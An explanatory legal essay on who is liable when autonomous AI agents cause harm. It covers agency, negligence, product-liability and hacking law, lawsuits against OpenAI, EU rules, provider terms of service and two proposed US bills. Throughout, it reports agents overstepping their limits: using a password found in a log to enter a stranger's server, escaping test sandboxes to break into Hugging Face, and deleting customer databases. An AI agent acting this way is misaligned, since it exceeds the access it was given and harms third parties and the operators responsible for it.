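*Agency law* covers people who act on behalf of others. An employer is usually liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but may avoid liability if the employee was on a personal errand, which lawyers call a frolic. The booking company can't use that defense. Dickinson Wright explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense.

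This helps the lab less than it seems to, because the lab still has to show that the booking company itself did something the law forbids. An employer is liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong, but an instrument can't commit a wrong. If the brakes of a well-maintained delivery van fail without warning, the van is the company's instrument, yet the company isn't automatically liable for the crash.

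The lab's most obvious claim against the company is *negligence*. The company left a working password for someone else's server where its agent could read it, and by late 2026 it could easily have known that agents sometimes use passwords they find. The lab could make a similar claim against the developer if the developer had seen this behaviour in tests and done little about it.

Even if the lab proves carelessness, it might not recover its $60,000, because American courts often refuse to award purely financial losses for negligence when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that had lost customers because a gas leak drove residents away. The lab could argue that its corrupted orders were property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

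A *product liability* claim would be against the agent's seller or developer, because the booking company sold no product. The lab would have to show that the agent is a product and that it was defective, for example because the harness let it use a password from an unrelated file without asking. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward, without finding that the chatbot was defective. According to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026), OpenAI asked a Florida federal court in October to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

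That argument is stronger for a chatbot that supplies facts than for an agent that signs in to a server, because the chatbot resembles a book and the agent resembles a machine. But the rule about purely financial losses often applies to product claims too.

The federal *hacking statute*, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. Those losses can include the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in and income lost because a service was interrupted, both of which are hard to recover in a negligence claim. But the Act prohibits *intentional* access without authorisation, and nobody at the booking company intended the agent to enter the lab's server or knew that it had.

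| Body of law | Whom the lab could sue | What helps the lab | Where the claim is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | The booking company | The company can't treat the agent as a separate person | It still has to prove a wrong by the company |
| Negligence | The booking company, the seller, the developer | Nobody had to intend the harm | Courts may not compensate purely financial loss |
| Product liability | The seller, the developer | The lab needn't have bought the product | The agent may not count as a product, or as a defective one |
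| Hacking statutes | Whoever intended the access | Repair costs and lost income count | Nobody intended it |

If the programmer had ordered the break-in, the lab would have a straightforward claim against him under the hacking statute. The law is much less well suited to a break-in that nobody ordered. The result could also change if the company's records showed that the agent had entered another firm's server in March and that managers had let it keep running unchanged, because the company would then find it much harder to deny knowledge.

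### "The AI did it" as a defence

Courts have generally rejected companies' attempts to blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger booked a flight after his grandmother's death, relying on the airline's chatbot, which told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow that. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was to blame and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

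The tribunal based Air Canada's liability on fault, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate and that the passenger had reasonably relied on the answer. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. In June 2026 a German court also held Google liable for its AI search summaries, a ruling that prompted Schneier and Sanders to argue that deployers should pay. Both cases concern what a company's system told the public, rather than an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer.

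California has gone further by statute. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code has applied to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under the section, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), such a defendant can't argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

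The section still lets defendants raise any other defence, offer evidence about what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable, and argue that another defendant or someone else was at fault. In the lab's case, the booking company could argue that the harness ignored a setting meant to block outside connections, or that the lab should have cancelled an old password.

Section 1714.46 also removes a defence without creating a claim, so the lab would still have to prove everything that negligence or a hacking statute requires. If the statute requires the company to have acted knowingly, the company could answer that it didn't know what the agent was doing. It would then be denying part of the lab's case rather than raising the forbidden defence, although the evidence for both is much the same. A court will have to decide how far a defendant may use the agent's independence to show its own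 ignorance, and the outcome of the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion could depend on the answer.

### Three suits against OpenAI

Three plaintiffs rely on the Hugging Face intrusion in suits against OpenAI, but Hugging Face is not one of them. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had indicated it would not take legal action and that the chip company Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face.

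| | LASST | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 1 June 2026, with a motion for a temporary injunction on 28 September | 16 November 2026 |
| Claims | Unfair competition, based on an alleged breach of California's hacking law | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance | Unfair competition, public nuisance |
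| Main orders sought | A ban on unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents, and legal fees | A temporary ban on developing models without independent safeguards and approval, and limits on ChatGPT | An end to the alleged practices, civil penalties, and return of money and profits |
| OpenAI's answer | The suit is "completely without merit" | It had already paused training of its most capable models, and policy should cover the whole industry | The suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found |

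Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, alleges that OpenAI broke California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act by knowingly entering Hugging Face's computers, or causing others to enter them, without permission. LASST cites section 1714.46 to answer the objection that the agents did it. But that section concerns harm to the plaintiff. As far as LASST knows, it was not hacked, and its only harm is the dozens of hours its staff spent explaining the intrusion to regulators and the public.

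This may be enough to let LASST sue. California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, and in 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Proving that OpenAI acted knowingly is harder. LASST's best evidence is probably what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, before the tests resumed. But those warnings concerned the sandbox and OpenAI's own systems, so they might show that OpenAI knew agents had escaped without showing that it knew they were inside Hugging Face.

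The order LASST wants has the same difficulty, because it would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" gaining unauthorised access through its agents, and OpenAI can say it has never done so. An order requiring specific precautions would be more useful. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST also wants changes to what LASST calls unsafe development practices.

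The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, dates from five weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The state had reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of the shooting at Florida State University. It alleges that OpenAI hid serious risks and deceived the public, including children, about how dangerous ChatGPT was. The state added the intrusions as evidence in its September motion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, the motion also quotes warnings from people at OpenAI about loss of control.

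Some of the requested orders would affect every user in the state. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* lists requested bans on offering ChatGPT to minors and on the system's use of first-person language. Florida argues that it only has to show that it will probably win, and doesn't have to prove separately that waiting would cause irreparable harm. But it has to connect break-ins by research agents to statements about a consumer chatbot, and Tom's Hardware doubts that the state law behind the motion applies to model development outside Florida.

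OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, published by Hindustan Times in late October, mentions the request for an injunction but no decision on it. The spokesperson said that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

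California's suit against OpenAI depends less on what anyone knew about a particular break-in. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, which would be unlawful even if no agent had escaped. It also claims that unsafe testing is a nuisance because it endangers a considerable number of people and the danger outweighs the testing's social value. OpenAI could answer that hacking tests protect the public, but the Attorney General objects to inadequate safeguards, not to testing itself, and argues that outsiders shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from a company's experiments.

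The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. IBTimes UK reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. There are two named defendants, so the total would be $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, and about $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion counted. It could be far higher if the court instead counted each person OpenAI had misled.

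KPBS says the state is seeking damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and court orders. Hugging Face therefore seems unlikely to recover its investigation costs from any of the three suits, even if all succeed. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had violated California law or created a public nuisance.

### What European law will cover

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. Under the directive, manufacturers, including the developers of AI systems, are liable for harm from their defective products even without proof of fault. Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier doesn't provide it as part of a business.

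The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, but an update that substantially changes the software can count as a new product.

A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This would be very hard for someone who can't see inside the model, so the directive gives claimants some help:

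- If the claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

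The company can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes that defence. A developer whose agents had already broken into other companies' systems would find it hard to use this defence for a later break-in.

The directive's main limit is the kind of loss it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Property used exclusively for work isn't covered, nor is data used for work, even if the data is also used privately. Financial loss alone isn't covered.

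This law excludes nearly all damage to businesses, which suffer most of the damage described in accounts of coding agents. If the dental agent had deleted the appointments of clinics in Lyon, neither the clinics nor the booking company could claim. A patient might be able to claim if the lost appointment delayed treatment and an infection spread, though the causal link could be disputed. A student whose coding agent wiped her family photos could claim the cost of recovering them, but she may have no loss to claim if she restored them from a backup for free.

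The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of those businesses. It dealt with claims based on fault, and in some cases it would have let a court presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. Companies could have used it as well as individuals. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Businesses therefore still depend on their contracts and on each country's rules about fault.

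The product rules also depend on national law, because they come from a directive. A directive tells governments what their laws must achieve, and each member state has until 9 December to pass its own version. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim can't sue a private company under the directive alone. The victim may instead have a claim against the state for failing to act.

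### What customers agree to

Most disputes between a coding tool's provider and its customer start with the terms of service. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined 14 policy documents in force in February 2026 from nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Cursor and Replit. Two researchers independently read each document and recorded its terms on ownership, responsibility, data and automated use.

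Contracts for AI coding tools usually give users rights in the output and make them responsible for checking it. Under OpenAI's terms, users own the output and must evaluate whether it is accurate and suitable. GitHub makes users responsible for ensuring that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe other people's rights. Replit, whose agent deleted Lemkin's database, warns that code from its AI may be wrong and accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of content on its service.

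Anthropic's consumer terms also cover "Actions", which include manipulating software and interacting with other systems. The terms state in capital letters that customers use Actions solely at their own risk, and they cap the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. If a customer had paid $240 over the relevant period and an agent then destroyed data worth $300,000, the customer would bear $299,760 of the loss.

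Several providers also require an *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's losses. Replit's users promise to cover any loss the company suffers because of their use of the platform, and JetBrains' users promise to cover claims about their inputs and outputs. Under its service terms, OpenAI indemnifies some business customers, but not those who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. This exclusion works a little like contributory negligence, since it gives customers a financial reason to leave the safeguards on.

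Treude concludes that these documents treat whatever an agent does as an extension of what its user intended, which is the amplification view written into a contract. That view makes more sense for a tool that completes lines of code than for an agent that carries out hundreds of steps overnight, and Treude asks whether it still suits such agents. The study covers standard terms, though, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better ones.

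The most widely discussed new terms come from a company outside the nine providers. Dickinson Wright's article reports that a company makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The article doesn't name the company, but the wording matches Meta's revised Commercial Terms. Under those terms, as quoted in National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" associated with Meta's AI features and the resulting content.

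Meta's revised terms cover advertising, business pages and similar services, not coding tools, but they raise unusually clearly the question of who is responsible when AI acts unasked. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* that the terms extend to features Meta switches on itself. Advertising agencies had complained that Meta's tools were translating text and adding images in live campaigns without being asked. Under the earlier wording, advertisers were responsible for AI output when they had chosen to use the tools. The revised terms would also make advertisers responsible for changes nobody at their company had requested, and advertisers would accept this by continuing to advertise.

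Meta has paused the new terms, which were due to take effect on 30 October and then on 20 November, according to *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026).

### Why a contract doesn't bind the people harmed

Contracts bind the people who agree to them. The crown laboratory never accepted the provider's terms, so the provider can't use them to defeat the lab's claim. The same goes for Hugging Face and for the patients of a clinic that has lost its records.

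An indemnity determines who bears the loss after the outsider has won. Suppose a court orders the agent's provider to pay the lab $100,000, and the booking company has promised to cover the provider's losses. The provider pays the lab and bills the booking company. If the booking company has only $30,000 left, the provider loses the other $70,000. The lab gets its money either way, because the promise is only between the provider and the booking company.

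The booking company might not owe the $30,000 either. Cursor's indemnity, for example, covers claims from unauthorised use, violations of law and content the customer submitted. A customer that had told its agent to stay on the customer's own systems could argue that none of these applies. According to National Law Review, whether an indemnity is enforceable depends on its wording, the claim and the applicable law. In California, a company can't use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. Under the new European rules, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, even one who accepted the terms.

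Contracts can still affect outsiders indirectly. If the terms warned customers never to let the agent run unsupervised near passwords, the provider can cite that warning as evidence of reasonable care. The lab may also sue only the booking company, because its carelessness is easier to prove. The provider's liability cap then keeps the booking company from recovering much of what it has to pay, so a small operator could go bankrupt while the provider, which is best able to fix the agent, pays almost nothing.

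### Two bills with different tests

Two proposals in Congress would change the position of outsiders such as the lab. Neither is law.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, builds on the federal hacking law. MeriTalk reports that the bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

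Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

| | AI Agent Accountability Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who would be liable | Operators and developers | Developers |
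| For what | Hacking by an agent | A model's unintended actions against third parties |
| State of mind | Operators: knowingly running the agent, with recklessness about the damage. Developers: knowing, or having reason to know, that it can hack | No intent to cause the harm |
| Kind of liability | Criminal and civil | Liability to those harmed |

The Hawley–Murphy bill deals with the gap in the hacking statutes by making liability depend on what people knew about the agent instead of whether they intended the break-in. Developers that test their models for hacking ability would find it hard to deny that knowledge, so their cases would mostly depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. Software has no state of mind, so to decide whether an operator was reckless, a court would presumably look at the people who ran the agent. The booking company knew that it was running an agent, but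 leaving one password in a log file may be careless rather than reckless, and the lab might then have a better claim against the developer.

"Reason to know" is an ordinary test for awarding damages but a low one for convicting someone of a crime. Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly or "face prison time". Someone could risk prison for overlooking a danger that a more careful person would have noticed, which is a good reason for any final text to define reasonable safeguards precisely.

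The SAFE AI Act draft seems to give the lab a simpler claim, because the action was unintended. But removing the need to prove intent doesn't by itself make a careful developer liable. The draft's effect would depend on which defences it left to developers and whether courts read it as covering purely financial losses.

Neither proposal clearly covers a deletion like the one at PocketOS. The agent used the company's token on the company's account, so it may not have hacked anybody, and an operator that loses its own data isn't obviously a third party. Such a company would still have to look first to the contract it accepted when it signed up.
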